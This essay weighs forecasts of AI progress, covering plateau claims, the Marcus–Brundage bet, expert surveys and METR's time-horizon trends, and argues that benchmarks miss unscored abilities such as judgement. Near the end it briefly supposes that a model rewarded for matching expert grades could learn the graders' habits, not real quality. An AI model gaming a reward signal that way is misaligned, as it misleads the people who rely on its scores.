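Predictions of an immediate plateau have a poor record. Many treated one disappointing release as the end of a trend. GPT-5 disappointed people who expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the improvement had arrived in smaller steps.

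The critics of GPT-4.5 had a better case. The model was OpenAI's largest and cost a great deal to run, yet OpenAI's much smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics. If "current methods" meant making pre-trained networks larger, OpenAI was getting smaller returns for its money. Progress continued because developers had added large-scale reinforcement learning. Whether current methods levelled off therefore depends on whether that addition counts as a new method or as more deep learning. Forecasters should specify which methods they mean, or sceptics and optimists will both be able to claim that the same result confirms their forecasts.

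Marcus also deserves some credit for *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He had recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules, and a language model that checks its proofs in Lean does this. But he expected the rule-based part to supply the reasoning that networks lacked. In the proofs of autumn 2026, the network found the arguments and Lean only checked them.

Optimists instead mistook skill at one task for the ability to do a whole job. Hinton was right that networks would get good at reading scans, but a radiologist also decides which scan to order, compares it with the patient's history and talks to other doctors. Recent forecasts may repeat this mistake. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that some influential forecasts have AI completing tasks by as early as 2027 that would take people years. METR's reported trend is too slow for that, even on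 METR's own tasks. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take until the middle of 2028.

People close to the subject have made underestimates too. Cotra's forecast already allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend, but within two months she acknowledged that it was too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

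In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a public bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include both scored and unscored work. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if a panel decides that AI has met the target, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it hasn't. At those stakes, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be even.

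Two of the tasks are learning the basics of a new video game within hours and converting written proofs into a form a computer can verify. Both can be checked automatically and look close to done. Three others are a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI has to succeed in at least one of these three even if it manages everything else. Judges might accept one of the recent mathematical results as the discovery. If they don't, the bet depends on whether a model can write a great book or screenplay, which no program can score.

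### What experts expect

Researchers who survey experts seldom ask whether current methods will level off. Most ask when machines will match people, and an expert who gives a late date may have doubts about the methods, investment or AI's ability to do physical work.

The exception is a survey by the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This clearly supports the sceptics, but the question's wording left unclear whether reinforcement learning on reasoning problems counted as a current approach. That method was still fairly new when people answered, and nearly all the mathematical results and long time horizons came afterwards.

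AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend as much on the question's wording as on a model of how AI will develop.

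In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether and when AI would reach general intelligence, and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in 2047. The experts' figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute also thinks the median expert has been substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

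LeCun still thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He expects them to lack a working model of the physical world however well they do on text, and he left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of system. Ord's objection is about cost, so he could be right about a slowdown in 2027 even if LeCun is wrong about what language models can learn.

### Abilities that the trends leave out

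By autumn 2026, steady gains in mathematics and programming showed that current methods had not reached a general ceiling, which would stop improvement at everything. The rate of gain had not fallen either, since the index and the time horizons both rose at least as fast as in 2024. A ceiling or a slowdown could still come later.

The same benchmark trends can't rule out a ceiling on unscored abilities, because they include almost no measurements of them. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on checkable tasks in two possible worlds, but their judgement improves by 5 points a year in one and not at all in the other. Every automatically scored benchmark would give the same results in both. More such tests would make the 15-point estimate more precise but wouldn't show which world we were in.

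METR's November update includes a few tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, whose team had asked researchers to grade AI-written papers, told the magazine he was not surprised.

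This supports the sceptics' claim that judgement lags behind, but it doesn't show that progress has levelled off, because when every model fails a task, the result can't show whether the newer ones came closer. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March, six months before GPT-6 Astra learned most of the games. The philosophy task may eventually be scored too. If METR can compare a model's marks with those of human experts, a developer can reward a model for matching the experts' marks, though the model might learn the experts' habits instead of what makes an argument good.

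Repeated human comparisons are better evidence, and the existing ones show improvement. Newer models have done better in Chatbot Arena's public votes and, by OpenAI's account, in experts' comparisons of office documents. So judgement has improved at least somewhat, at least in short replies and documents. Hardly anyone has compared old and new models in the same way on choosing a research direction or getting along with colleagues over several months. METR could start with its own task by keeping the designs models produced in 2026 and having its staff judge them alongside later models' designs, without knowing which model produced each one.
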